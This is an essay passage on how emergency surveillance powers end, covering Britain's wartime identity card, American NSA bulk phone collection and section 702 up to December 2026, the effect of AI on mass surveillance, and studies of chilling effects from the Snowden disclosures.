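On 7 December 1950 Police Constable Harold Muckle stopped Clarence Henry Willcock, the 54-year-old manager of a dry-cleaning firm, as he drove through Finchley in north London. Most accounts say Willcock was speeding, although The Independent found nothing in the court records to suggest an offence. Muckle asked for his identity card. Willcock, who had twice stood for Parliament as a Liberal, said he was a Liberal and against this sort of thing. Muckle handed him a form requiring him to produce the card within 48 hours, and Willcock threw it on the pavement.

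In court Willcock argued that the emergency was plainly over and that the act had ended with it. The magistrates convicted him but imposed no punishment. He appealed, and in June 1951 seven senior judges upheld the conviction because no Order in Council had ended the act. Two of them had doubts, and one of the two, Mr Justice Devlin, worried that the public would come to see the continuing emergency as "a sort of statutory fiction", according to the case summary *Clarence Henry Willcock v Muckle*.

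Lord Goddard, the Lord Chief Justice, then criticised the police, calling it wholly unreasonable to routinely demand a card from every motorist. Parliament had passed the act for security, he said, and using it like this in peacetime tended to "turn law-abiding subjects into lawbreakers" and made people less willing to help the police.

The ruling left the power legally intact. But the day after Goddard's rebuke, the government withdrew the 1941 order, and the Metropolitan Police told officers to demand cards only when they suspected a serious crime or desertion. Four months earlier, the Home Secretary had told MPs that it was not for him to instruct the police on the matter (Hansard, 1951). The rebuke brought about most of what Bevan had sought unsuccessfully as a member of the Cabinet.

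Ministers still meant to keep the cards. The prime minister, Clement Attlee, refused a comprehensive review, and a backbencher complained that no single minister was responsible for the system. Bevan's successor at the health ministry, Hilary Marquand, said that without the national register he would have to create one for the National Health Service (NHS).

In a Lords debate on the cards that July, the Marquess of Reading pointed to another wartime statute, the Courts (Emergency Powers) Act, which contained an identical clause on how it would end (Hansard, 1951). Ministers had ended that act the previous October. They treated the emergency as over for a law they no longer wanted, but as continuing for the identity cards. This is a clear example of a temporary power that lasted because the people who had to end it found it useful.

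### Why the cards ended

The card's opponents also thought it did little good. About 10,000 deserters were still at large in 1951 and evidently managed without valid cards. Goddard told the Lords about a man who had defrauded the Post Office Savings Bank 84 times, although the rules required him to show an identity card at each withdrawal. A friend of Reading's lost his card and could not get a ration book without one, so he went to an office in the next street and got a new card by giving his name and address. These are opponents' stories, and nobody counted the frauds the card prevented. But the card's defenders in the debate talked mostly about administrative convenience and only briefly about security.

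Civil servants had also weighed the register's cost against its value. In Agar's account, it cost about £800,000 a year. Other offices could provide some of its services for £222,000, and officials valued the rest, chiefly the ability to find a particular person, at £300,000 to £500,000. On those figures, the register lost between £78,000 and £278,000 a year. The best argument for keeping it was that rebuilding it in another war would cost £1 million, so the expense made sense only if war was likely within roughly four to thirteen years. With British troops fighting in Korea, it was reasonable to think it might be. The figures also leave out the security services' use of the register, which outsiders could not value.

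Accounts of the abolition differ. *Identity cards and the ghost of Mr Willcock*, a 2006 newspaper column, describes a popular revolt, after which the Conservatives won the 1951 election on a promise to "set the people free" and promptly scrapped the card. In Egan's account, Willcock was indignant and found some prominent allies, but his campaign soon lost momentum, the Liberal manifesto did not mention the cards, and the issue almost disappeared during the election campaign. In mid-November the new health minister, Harry Crookshank, had no statement to make about them.

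Bellamy's later article, *Why no population register in peacetime?*, put more weight on money and on disputes between departments. An official committee was already examining the register's future in 1949, a year before Muckle stopped Willcock, so the case cannot have started the government's doubts, though it may well have settled them. Many civil servants expected the Korean War to save the register, but after Goddard's remarks any minister who kept it would have had to defend it against the country's most senior criminal judge.

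Crookshank announced on 21 February 1952 that the public no longer needed to carry the cards. According to Hansard (1952), he expected to save about £500,000 and 1,500 staff. By October the estimated saving had risen to £1 million for the year, before deducting the cost of maintaining a separate NHS register and some other expenses. Food rationing, which had made the card so hard to refuse, continued without it until 1954.

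The NHS kept using the wartime identity numbers after the cards were abolished. It needed to tell patients apart and prevent duplicate entries on doctors' lists, and keeping the old numbers avoided having to issue new ones. Crookshank told people without a medical card to keep their identity card as a record of their number. Doctors still had to write the numbers on their forms that summer, which annoyed at least one MP.

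Government departments also kept much of their access to information. Crookshank said they could get a good deal of it from National Insurance records instead. A Treasury official had predicted in 1948 that the police and security services would find other sources if the register went. Abolition ended the duty to carry a card and the constable's power to demand one, the parts people had resented, but it did much less to reduce what the state knew about them.

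### The schemes of 2006 and 2025

Officials considered new population registers into the late 1960s, but no government adopted one until Tony Blair's. The Identity Cards Act 2006 provided for a card and a National Identity Register, which was to hold fingerprints and other personal details. Agar observed in 2005 that ministers had proposed cards as a remedy for underage drinking, then for identity theft, illegal working and benefit fraud, and later for terrorism. He expected the scheme to struggle because it was not linked to anything like the wartime ration book.

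The government planned to enrol people when they applied for passports. Peers resisted this as "creeping compulsion" (The Register, *'Fascist' ID database worries Lords*, 2006). Charles Clarke, then Home Secretary, boasted that a future Conservative government would find the scheme very difficult to reverse.

The scheme turned out to be easy to abolish, because few people had bought a card and no public service depended on one. The coalition that took office in May 2010 repealed the act that year, and officials destroyed the register early in 2011. The Register (2010) reported that Alan Johnson, Home Secretary in the previous Labour government, told the Commons that cancellation would lose money, because the government would give up fee income and still have to pay to close the scheme. The new government kept the separate cards for foreign nationals, so British citizens escaped a requirement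 that continued for many immigrants, much as one would expect from Waldron's objection to the idea of balance.

In September 2025 Keir Starmer announced a national digital ID, which his government had previously insisted it would not introduce. People would have needed it to prove their right to work. Nearly 3 million people signed a parliamentary petition against the plan, and in January 2026 government sources told reporters that ministers would drop the requirement, according to Biometric Update's *UK to reverse course on mandatory use of national digital ID*. In July the incoming prime minister, Andy Burnham, abandoned the scheme. SC Media's *UK government scraps controversial digital ID card scheme* (2026) put its projected cost at £1.8 billion over three years, and the government said it would use the savings to cut household electricity bills.

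All three schemes ended within months of a change of prime minister, and each time the new government could cite the savings. The two later ones were easier to stop because hardly anybody relied on them yet. Britain's wartime card was part of daily life, but ministers could end it by order and departments had other records to fall back on. Keeping the register accurate also took nearly two-thirds of its staff time in the first half of 1947. A modern register that updated automatically from tax and health records would be cheaper to maintain, so a finance ministry would have less reason to want to abolish it.

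Identity checks have continued without a national scheme. Employers must still confirm that new staff may work in Britain, and private companies offer digital checks for employment, renting a home and financial services. *New government stops national Digital ID scheme*, a statement from the technology industry's trade body, techUK, values that business at £2.05 billion. In July, the future of the government's planned digital wallet for official documents was unclear. In September, *UK lawmakers grapple with divide between working digital ID sector, future plans* (Burt, 2026) reported that lawmakers were still debating the wallet's design and that certified private verification was close to becoming mandatory.

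## American communications surveillance from 2001 to 2026

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk in late 2001. The government did not acknowledge this until a contractor, Edward Snowden, leaked documents in June 2013. Americans therefore lacked the chance to object that people had in wartime Britain, where everyone knew about the identity card and anyone who disliked it could write to an MP or go to court.

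The phone-records programme has since ended. A second programme, which also grew out of the response to the 11 September 2001 attacks, intercepts the messages of foreigners abroad and incidentally collects Americans' messages. The law authorising it expired in June 2026, but the programme is still running.

### The Church Committee and the 1978 Act

In 1975 and 1976 a Senate committee chaired by Frank Church investigated the intelligence agencies and found that they had spied on Americans for decades. Telegraph companies had given the NSA copies of international telegrams since 1945. The CIA had opened letters, and the FBI had bugged Martin Luther King's hotel rooms and tried to ruin him.

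Congress responded with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), which created a special court. To wiretap someone inside the United States for intelligence purposes, an agency now had to persuade a judge that the person was probably working for a foreign power. The court met in secret and heard only the government's lawyers, but it considered each target individually.

The 1978 Act is a good example of Tushnet's social learning, and its procedure is still in use. In 2025, individual orders under it covered 606 targets, 49 of them Americans, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). The two programmes that began after 2001 operate on a far larger scale because they do not need a judge to approve each target.

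### From one phone number to a million

For more than four years the NSA collected phone records on presidential authority alone. In May 2006 the FISA court approved the programme under section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress had passed in October 2001. Section 215 let the FBI demand business records that were relevant to an investigation. The government argued that all the phone records were relevant because records of terrorists' calls were among them.

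Medine (2014) told Congress in *Statement of David Medine* that phone companies had to send the NSA nearly all their call records every day. Each record listed the two phone numbers and the call's date, time and length, but not what the callers said. The NSA kept the records for five years. Government lawyers relied on the third-party doctrine, the rule that people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for records they hand to a company. The Supreme Court has since narrowed that doctrine, most recently in *Chatrie v. United States* in June 2026.

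To search the database, an analyst needed a starting number, or seed. One of 22 designated officials first had to find reasonable suspicion that the seed was connected to terrorism. The analyst could then see every number in contact with the seed (the first hop), every number in contact with those (the second hop), and every number in contact with the second-hop numbers (the third hop).

If each phone is in contact with 100 others and none of these contacts overlap, the first hop from a seed reaches 100 numbers, the second 10,000, and the third 1,000,000. Including the seed, a two-hop search covers 10,101 numbers and a three-hop search covers 1,010,101. In 2012 the NSA used around 300 seeds. On these assumptions, three-hop searches from those seeds would reach about 300 million numbers, close to the population of the United States.

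Social circles overlap a great deal, so the true figure was lower. However, a single taxi firm or bank helpline can link thousands of strangers. From late 2012, the database ran these searches automatically and put the results in a separate store, which analysts could search without showing new grounds for suspicion. A person could therefore end up in that store because a friend's dentist had once called a suspect.

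### What the oversight board found

Medine chaired the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that Congress created on the advice of the 9/11 Commission. After Snowden's leak, the board studied the phone programme with access to classified briefings and the court's secret rulings. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years, the programme had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway.

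This is unusually good evidence about what a security measure achieved. The board also gave the intelligence agencies its draft analysis of the programme's effectiveness so that they could correct the facts, and they could have offered a better example then. Defenders could still argue that the programme provided reassurance, since it sometimes showed that a foreign plot had no American connection. The board accepted this but doubted that cases posing no threat to the country justified collecting everyone's records. Two of the board's five members disagreed with parts of the analysis and with two of the twelve recommendations.

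The board also concluded that section 215 did not authorise the programme. The records had no link to any specific investigation when the NSA collected them, and the word "relevant" loses its meaning if it covers every call in the country. The statute gave the power to the FBI and did not mention the NSA.

However, the board found no sign that anyone had used the records for anything except counterterrorism. The many breaches of the court's rules came from the programme's size and complexity. On this evidence, function creep was still only a risk in 2014. The board still expected a chilling effect on journalists' sources and advocacy groups, which researchers could test for once the public knew about the programme.

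Secrecy also undermined the sunset clause. Congress twice postponed section 215's expiry while the programme was running, but the public could not know that renewing this power over business records also meant continuing to collect phone records in bulk. No FISA court judge wrote an opinion explaining why the programme was legal until August 2013, seven years after the court first approved it.

### The 2015 reform and the 2020 lapse

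In June 2015 Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. Phone companies kept the records, and with the court's approval the NSA could obtain those within two hops of a seed, meaning the seed's contacts and their contacts. In 2018 the NSA began deleting every record it had received this way because some companies had sent data the NSA had no right to hold. It shut the system down in 2019.

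Section 215 expired in March 2020 because the House and Senate had not agreed on a renewal. They kept negotiating, but the House dropped the bill in late May after President Trump threatened a veto. The law reverted to its pre-2001 text, which covers only a few kinds of business, such as hotels, car-rental firms and transport companies. Investigations begun before the expiry could still use the broader version.

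This is an exception to the ratchet, because a power adopted in a crisis grew enormously in secret, then shrank to roughly its earlier legal form within nineteen years. It probably helped that the programme had produced so few results. But the government has other ways to obtain records, including subpoenas and purchases from data brokers, companies that collect and resell personal information. British departments likewise found other sources after the national register closed. The older business-records power also remains in use. ODNI reported that in 2025 this power produced information involving 268,369 identifiers that people use to communicate, up from 63,260 in 2024.

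### Delayed-notice warrants

Section 213 of the Patriot Act, which never had an expiry date, let federal agents search a home in secret and notify the occupant weeks later. Police normally give notice at the time of the search. To allow the delay, a judge had to agree that immediate notice might do harm, for instance by leading a suspect to flee or destroy evidence. Supporters of the act presented delayed notice as a way to avoid tipping off terrorists.

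Investigators used delayed-notice warrants mostly in drug cases. In the year to September 2013, the federal courts counted about 11,000 requests for these warrants or for extensions of the delay. More than 9,000 concerned drugs, and only about 50 concerned terrorism.

Section 213 covered any federal crime from the start, much as the French emergency statute covered climate protesters. Some courts had allowed delayed notice in drug cases before 2001, so the act partly wrote an existing practice into law. Police use of the power drifted from the reason Congress was given for it. The safeguards are stronger than in the NSA's programmes. A judge approves each warrant, the suspect eventually learns of the search, and in 2006 Congress required the annual count that revealed how many cases involved drugs.

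### How section 702 works

The second programme began as warrantless wiretapping under President George W. Bush, and Congress wrote it into law in 2008 as section 702 of FISA.

Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence ask the FISA court to approve certifications, which describe the kinds of intelligence they want to collect. They also submit rules for choosing targets and for handling and searching the data. The court reviews these documents but does not approve individual targets. Analysts then select foreigners they reasonably believe are outside the United States and likely to have useful information. They send a target's phone number or email address to an American company, which must hand over the communications.

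Section 702 surveillance had 349,823 targets in 2025, 30% more than two years earlier. If a target emails a cousin in Chicago, the NSA also receives the cousin's messages to the target. Officials call this incidental collection. In 2023 the oversight board concluded that it brings in a substantial amount of Americans' communications, according to Reason's *Trump Backs Section 702 Reauthorization After Once Calling To 'KILL FISA'* (2026).

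The FBI receives data on the about 3% of targets that are relevant to its full national security investigations. Its agents can then search this data for an American by name, phone number or email address without a warrant. These searches cause most of the controversy, since few people in Congress object to reading the messages of foreign spies.

Supporters reply that the government has already collected the messages lawfully. Stewart Baker, a former NSA general counsel, told Congress in January that requiring a separate warrant to look at them would be a mistake, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). A warrant is also hard to obtain for someone who has done nothing wrong, such as the victim of a foreign hacking attempt. Critics answer that the Fourth Amendment protects the American in the conversation, whoever the original target was. A federal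 judge in Brooklyn agreed in one case that the FBI's warrantless searches were unconstitutional but let prosecutors keep the evidence, according to Locke Step's *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*. In 2024 an amendment requiring a warrant failed in the House on a 212–212 tie.

The programme's purposes also widened, this time after a public vote, when Congress added international drug trafficking to the definition of foreign intelligence in 2024. In February 2025 the FISA court rejected the government's first application to collect intelligence on this subject because the NSA's and CIA's rules did not protect Americans strictly enough. It approved a revised version in April. The rejection is a small piece of evidence that the court does not approve requests automatically.

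### Why the FBI's searches fell

According to Locke Step, the FISA court found in a 2022 opinion that the FBI had made more than 278,000 improper searches, including searches for 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. Newsmax's *Trump Signs 10-Day FISA Fix After House GOP Revolt* (2026) reports that agents also searched for people connected with racial-justice protests and with the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021.

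The number of searches has since fallen steeply. The FBI's reporting year runs from December to November.

| Year to November | Searches for Americans | Main influences |
|---|---:|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | One hacking investigation accounted for about 1.9 million |
| 2022 | 119,383 | New search settings, procedures and training |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Agents had to justify a search beforehand |
| 2024 | 5,518 | A new law required prior approval and banned most searches solely for evidence of crime |
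| 2025 | 7,413 | First increase in this series |

The FBI originally put the 2021 total at just under 3.4 million, according to Nextgov's *FBI Ran Over 3 Million Searches on Americans' Electronic Data* (2022). It later stopped counting repeated uses of the same search term, which lowered the total by about 13%. The Dayton Daily News reported that analysts ran the 1.9 million searches to look for potential victims of attempted attacks on critical infrastructure. Without those searches, the 2021 total would be about 1.1 million, and the fall to 119,383 in 2022 would still be nearly 90%.

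Most of that fall therefore reflects real changes in how the FBI worked. Before, an agent's search covered section 702 data by default; afterwards, agents had to choose to include it. The 2024 law made this opt-in compulsory and also required a written justification and approval from a supervisor or lawyer. Searches fell by another 90% that year. This is strong evidence that simple procedural rules can sharply reduce the use of a surveillance power without abolishing it.

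They may also have stopped some useful searches. *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) reports that the oversight board's staff raised the possibility that agents had become reluctant to make proper searches. ODNI described the 34% rise in 2025 as slight. About half the terms used that year concerned targets or subjects of FBI investigations, and about a tenth were used in searches meant to protect the person.

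These figures are counts of search terms rather than people, and they exaggerate the number of Americans affected. One American may have ten search terms, including several email addresses, and if even one term in a batch of 50 belongs to an American, the FBI counts all 50.

A more serious problem is that the annual count has understated the number of searches. Analysts could filter the results of a broad search to show one American's messages without recording this as a search for that person. In March 2026 the FISA court reportedly ruled that such filtering was a search and ordered the agencies to rebuild their tools. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* points out that unrecorded searches are missing from both the audits and the annual count. The Volokh Conspiracy, which favours section 702, says the FBI now records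 each use of its filter. Until the government publishes the ruling, nobody outside it can tell how much too low the figures for earlier years are.

The same uncertainty affects the FBI's compliance rate. A government fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), puts it at 98.9%, but the figure covers only searches that the FBI identified as searches for Americans.

### The lapse of June 2026

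Section 702 was due to expire in April 2026. President Trump, who had written "KILL FISA" two years earlier, asked for an 18-month renewal without changes, but his party split over a warrant requirement. Congress passed a ten-day extension, then a 45-day one. The House voted 235 to 191 for a three-year renewal that included an unrelated ban on a digital dollar, but the Senate refused to take it up.

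On 11 June the House rejected another short extension by 198 votes to 218, and the law expired the next day. Democrats objected to Trump's choice of a housing regulator as acting director of national intelligence, and some Republicans wanted a warrant requirement.

Collection continued because the law lets existing certifications run until they expire. The court had approved the latest ones in March, so companies must keep complying until 17 March 2027. According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, Jay Clayton, who became director of national intelligence in July, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection. He still wanted a prompt renewal because companies might start refusing to comply.

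The sunset clause has therefore worked more like a year's notice, which avoids a sudden gap in intelligence and gives Congress time to negotiate changes. It also means that the lapse cannot show how much security the programme provides. Officials say that nearly two-thirds of the President's Daily Brief, an intelligence summary, contained section 702 information in 2025. That shows how heavily they rely on the programme, but some of the information may be available from other sources.

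The oversight board's staff learned of threats to people and infrastructure that searches for Americans' communications had helped stop. This is better evidence, but the staff could not describe most of it in public. The board has been weaker since January 2025, when Trump dismissed its three Democratic members and left it without a quorum.

Congress is also debating renewal before the most important evidence has been published. The government had to release the court's March ruling, or a summary, by 13 September. In late October two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff, complained that it was still secret, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. The Justice Department has reportedly appealed against the ruling.

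### Where it stands in December 2026

Supporters of Section 702 want to renew it before the new Congress meets in January, when Democrats will control both chambers. Jim Himes, the Democrat in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, expects a renewal next year to produce "a very different 702" (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). He supports the programme and sees this as a reason to hurry.

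The most likely route to renewal is the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. More than 25 civil society groups oppose this route because members would have no separate vote on a warrant requirement. Richman (2026) reported in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill* that on 3 December the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, began the process for a Senate vote on a package that may include the defence bill, but that negotiators had not released its text. Section 702 remains expired, and surveillance continues under the March certifications.

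Even a warrant rule would change nothing for most people affected by the programme. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) observes that the proposals cover only searches for Americans, so the agencies could still search for a foreigner's messages without a warrant.

### What AI changes

Until recently, an agency could collect far more than its staff could read. If each of the 349,823 targets sends or receives 50 messages a day, the total is about 17.5 million messages a day. At ten seconds each, a person could read 2,880 in an eight-hour day, so the agency would need more than 6,000 full-time readers with knowledge of many languages. If the messages average 100 words, a language model that costs 15 cents per million words could read them all for about $260 a day.

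These figures are invented, but the difference is so large that the exact assumptions hardly matter. A shortage of staff used to protect people whose messages were stored but never read. AI removes much of that protection, even if the law and the amount of data collected stay the same.

It also makes it harder to apply rules that depend on someone searching for a named American. An AI system could read all the collected communications and produce a list of suspicious people without an analyst typing in a name. It is unclear whether that would count as a search for each American on the list. The dispute over filters raised a simpler version of this question, and the agencies and the court reportedly gave different answers.

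Automated reading brings more mistakes too. If a model wrongly flagged one message in a thousand, it would raise about 17,500 false alarms a day in this example. Agents would have to investigate innocent people or learn to ignore the warnings. But the same technology could also hide Americans' names before an analyst saw a message. It could check every search as well, while auditors now rely on what agents record. Whether AI increases or reduces intrusion depends largely on how agencies use it.

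In June 2026 Trump ordered the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, replacing a Biden administration directive that had centred on civil rights and privacy, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Democrats plan to examine agencies' AI surveillance tools when they take over Congress.

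### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wanted the Pentagon to promise not to use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The government refused to accept any restrictions, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026). The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk.

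Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February that the law had not kept up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine these records into a profile of almost anyone. The FISA court does not supervise these purchases.

The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it said was already illegal, and that it needed to use the models for all lawful purposes. It argued that a private supplier should not have a veto over military decisions. The government also told the courts that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

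The phone-records programme is a good reason to doubt that "lawful" is a sufficient limit. Government lawyers considered it lawful for years and the FISA court agreed in secret, but the oversight board later found that the statute did not authorise it. A company's contract is also a weak safeguard, because voters do not choose its terms, the company can change them, and an agency that dislikes them can go to a competitor. Congress could instead restrict what agencies may do with purchased data and automated analysis, whichever company supplies the model.

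The courts have split so far. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, an appeals court accepted the security argument and upheld the Pentagon's designation 2–1. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

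The government has tried to prevent similar disputes with other suppliers. In April its procurement agency proposed a contract clause that would let the government use AI systems for "any lawful Government purpose" (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *April 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Trump's June order requires agencies to end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly limit lawful use, although the NSA reportedly kept its access to Anthropic's Mythos model under a limited waiver.

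## What people stopped reading after the 2013 surveillance disclosures

The oversight board expected the NSA's phone-records programme to have a chilling effect, but American courts had been wary of such predictions. In February 2013, in *Clapper v. Amnesty International*, the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to NSA surveillance, partly because it saw the plaintiffs' fear of being watched as a self-inflicted injury. Even the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who wrote an early classic account of chilling effects in 1978, thought its assumptions about human behaviour were "most likely unprovable".

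Edward Snowden's leaks, four months after that ruling, gave researchers a way to test them. Public knowledge of the surveillance changed within days in June 2013, while the surveillance itself stayed the same. If people then began to avoid subjects that might interest the NSA, traffic to pages on those subjects should have fallen while traffic to other pages held up. Social scientists call this a natural experiment, because an outside event changed people's circumstances at a time no researcher chose. It is weaker than a real experiment because almost everyone heard the news at once, which left no unaffected group for comparison.

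### Forty-eight Wikipedia articles

The Department of Homeland Security has a list of words that its analysts look for on social media. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, matched the words in the list's terrorism category to 48 English Wikipedia articles. Some of these words were plainly sensitive, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", but others included "Pakistan" and "pirates". Together the articles drew more than 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014.

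Penney also recruited 415 people online to rate each topic from 1 to 5. They rated how private it was, whether reading about it might get them into trouble with the government, whether they would delete their browsing history afterwards, and how likely they would be to avoid it if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The avoidance ratings averaged 2.62, below the scale's midpoint of 3, so the average rater leaned slightly towards reading about the topics anyway. Penney, however, took this average as a sign that people would stay away.

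Average monthly views fell from 2.78 million before the disclosures to 2.25 million after them, a drop of about 19%. Since a gradual decline could produce the same result, Penney fitted one trend line to the months before June 2013 and another to the months after:

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Dₜ + β₃Pₜ + εₜ

Yₜ is the number of views in month t, Dₜ is 0 before June 2013 and 1 from then on, Pₜ counts the months since the disclosures, and εₜ is random variation. β₀ is the starting level and β₁ the monthly trend before the disclosures. β₂ measures any sudden change in June, and β₃ the change in trend afterwards. If people were scared off at first and then gradually returned, β₂ would be negative and β₃ positive. If they grew steadily more cautious, both would be negative.

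With all 48 articles in the model, views dropped by about 995,000 in June, roughly a third of the May total. Two wars in Gaza distorted this result by sending readers to the article on Hamas, which had 1.2 million views in July 2014, compared with about 72,000 in an ordinary month. Without that article, the drop was 693,617 views, or 24%, and the trend turned from a gain of 41,421 views a month to a loss of 26,092.

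English Wikipedia as a whole also lost about 15% of its views that June. Penney subtracted this decline and attributed the remaining drop of about 10 percentage points to surveillance, then ran the same model on groups of articles that readers had less reason to avoid.

| Articles | Change in June 2013 | Trend afterwards |
|---|---:|---|
| 47 on terrorism, without Hamas | −24% | Turned from rising to falling |
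| 30 on terrorism that raters found most sensitive | −26% | Turned from rising to falling |
| 23 on domestic security agencies and related topics | −19%, not statistically significant | No significant change |
| 34 on infrastructure, such as bridges | −2%, not statistically significant | No significant change |
| All of English Wikipedia | −15% | No significant change |

The infrastructure articles support Penney's interpretation well. The security articles support it less, because their 19% drop is not far from the terrorism articles' 26%. Penney stressed that the 19% drop was not statistically significant, but this means only that the true change could have been zero, not that the two groups behaved differently. When Penney corrected for the fact that one month's traffic tends to resemble the last, the drops became 7% for the security articles and 25% for the terrorism articles. That difference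 is much clearer, but it depends heavily on the choice of statistical method.

### Boston, the summer and the move to phones

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, was suing the NSA at the time, and Penney gave evidence for the foundation. The government hired a statistician, Alan Salzberg, to respond. In *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019), he pointed out that 35 of the 48 articles had their busiest month before May 2013, and only two in May. This objection is weak because one news story can produce a busy month, and an article that peaked in 2012 could still lose readers in June 2013.

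The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 is a more serious problem. The article on ammonium nitrate, a chemical that news reports linked to the bombs, had 138,363 views that month, against an average of 49,316 in March and May. Views of the article on jihad more than doubled. Such curiosity would have faded by the summer even without Snowden's leaks. Salzberg also found that these articles had fewer readers in the summer months, which made up six of the 15 months after the disclosures but only three of the 17 before. Salzberg still found a significant change after moving the break in the model to April or May.

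*Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney* (2019) tested four possible break dates by repeatedly leaving out a month and measuring how well the model fitted. A break in June outperformed one in March, April or May in 46 of 48 tests, including tests that left out the articles on jihad and ammonium nitrate. The tests show that June was the best of the four dates, though they are not independent confirmations because they reused much of the same traffic.

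They do less to rule out the Boston explanation, because a burst of interest that had died down by June would also produce a drop in June. Removing two articles deals with the most obvious cases, but people following the news from Boston may also have looked up improvised explosive devices, the topic raters found most sensitive.

The two experts also disagreed about how long any effect lasted. Salzberg added data for July 2015 to November 2018 and found that the articles' average traffic was back to about its earlier peak in many months. Penney objected that the newer figures included views on phones, while the original ones covered only desktop computers. Including phones raised the count for the article on Hamas by more than 100,000 views in a single month.

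That objection is correct, but it also weakens Penney's claim of a long-term decline. *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, the Signpost, noted that phones had gradually been replacing desktop computers, so desktop views would have declined anyway. The comparison articles support Penney, because their trend showed no similar turn even though their readers were presumably moving to phones too.

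Penney's estimates also imply a loss that is hard to believe. If the earlier trend had continued, the 47 articles would have had about 3.5 million views in August 2014. The estimated loss for that month is about 1.7 million views, nearly half. To cause a loss that large, fear of the NSA would have had to keep growing for more than a year after the news broke.

A simpler explanation is that readers' interests changed. The keywords dated from 2011 and included Al Qaeda but not the Islamic State. Salzberg found that the main article on the Islamic State averaged more than 600,000 views a month from July 2015, more than any of the 48 articles. The disclosures may well have deterred some readers in the summer of 2013, perhaps several in every hundred, but the evidence for a permanent effect is weak.

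### Google searches

Penney took the design from an earlier study by Alex Marthews, a privacy activist, and Catherine Tucker, a professor at MIT's business school. *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2014) used Google's public data on 282 search terms in eleven countries. Some terms came from the same Homeland Security list, others were personally embarrassing, and popular searches served as a rough comparison group.

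Independent raters judged how likely each search term was to get them into trouble with the government and, separately, with a friend. People who fear the state would likely avoid mainly the terms rated risky with the government, while those who worry more generally about strangers seeing their searches would likely avoid embarrassing terms too.

*Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on the statistics blog StatsChat, described the result as small but definite. Americans' use of Google kept growing, but their searches for words that might interest the government fell slightly. Penney and The Signpost both put the fall at 5%. Another version of the paper reports a fall of roughly 10% for the terms raters thought most likely to cause trouble with the government. According to Priceonomics, Americans did not cut back on personally sensitive searches such as "escorts", but people in other countries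 did.

Tucker had seen good reasons to expect no effect, as she explained in a note published in Wittes (2014), *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*. The American pattern fits a fear of the government in particular, but it also fits the Boston explanation, since the bombing was mainly an American story and interest in it would have faded there by the summer. The bombing cannot explain why people abroad made fewer embarrassing searches, so that drop is better evidence that the disclosures changed behaviour.

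Another weakness of Google's data is that they show each term's share of all searches, on a scale from 0 to 100, rather than the number of people who searched for it. If people start searching more for football scores, the index for "dirty bomb" falls even if just as many people search for it. Some users may also have switched to another search engine for the same searches.

Sören Preibusch looked instead at whether people took steps to protect themselves. He used data from Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and usage figures for Tor, a browser that hides its users' identity. According to Penney's summary of the study, people changed their behaviour immediately after the disclosures, but the change faded quickly. Preibusch's data end in January 2014, only about seven months after the leaks.

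### Surveys and a laboratory experiment

Surveys can detect caution that doesn't show up in web traffic. Strategic Study India (2016) describes a survey in which 87% of American adults had heard about Snowden's disclosures. Of those, about a third said they had changed their internet or phone habits, and 13% (about 11% of all adults) had avoided certain terms online. Another common change was talking more in person and less by phone.

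Other surveys give much larger numbers. A set of slides, *Surveillance Impacts Presentation*, cites a 2017 survey in which 78% of American internet users said government surveillance chilled their online speech. The two surveys asked different things, and it is easier to agree that surveillance makes you careful than to name something you stopped doing. The privacy scholar Daniel Solove has pointed out that if courts took such statements at face value, anyone could prove a chilling effect by claiming one. Wikipedia readers, by contrast, did not know that anyone would study their behaviour, so they had no reason to exaggerate.

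In a 2013 laboratory experiment, Yoan Hermstrüwer and Stephan Dickert found little evidence that people conform more when their embarrassing behaviour might be exposed online. They concluded that privacy scholars had overstated the danger. According to Penney, participants could choose whether to accept exposure, so those who did may already have been inclined to follow social norms. Participants also risked public embarrassment, which is quite different from attention from an intelligence agency. The experiment is therefore evidence against the idea that being visible always makes people conform, but it provides little evidence about the effects of fear of the state.

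### Informers in East Germany

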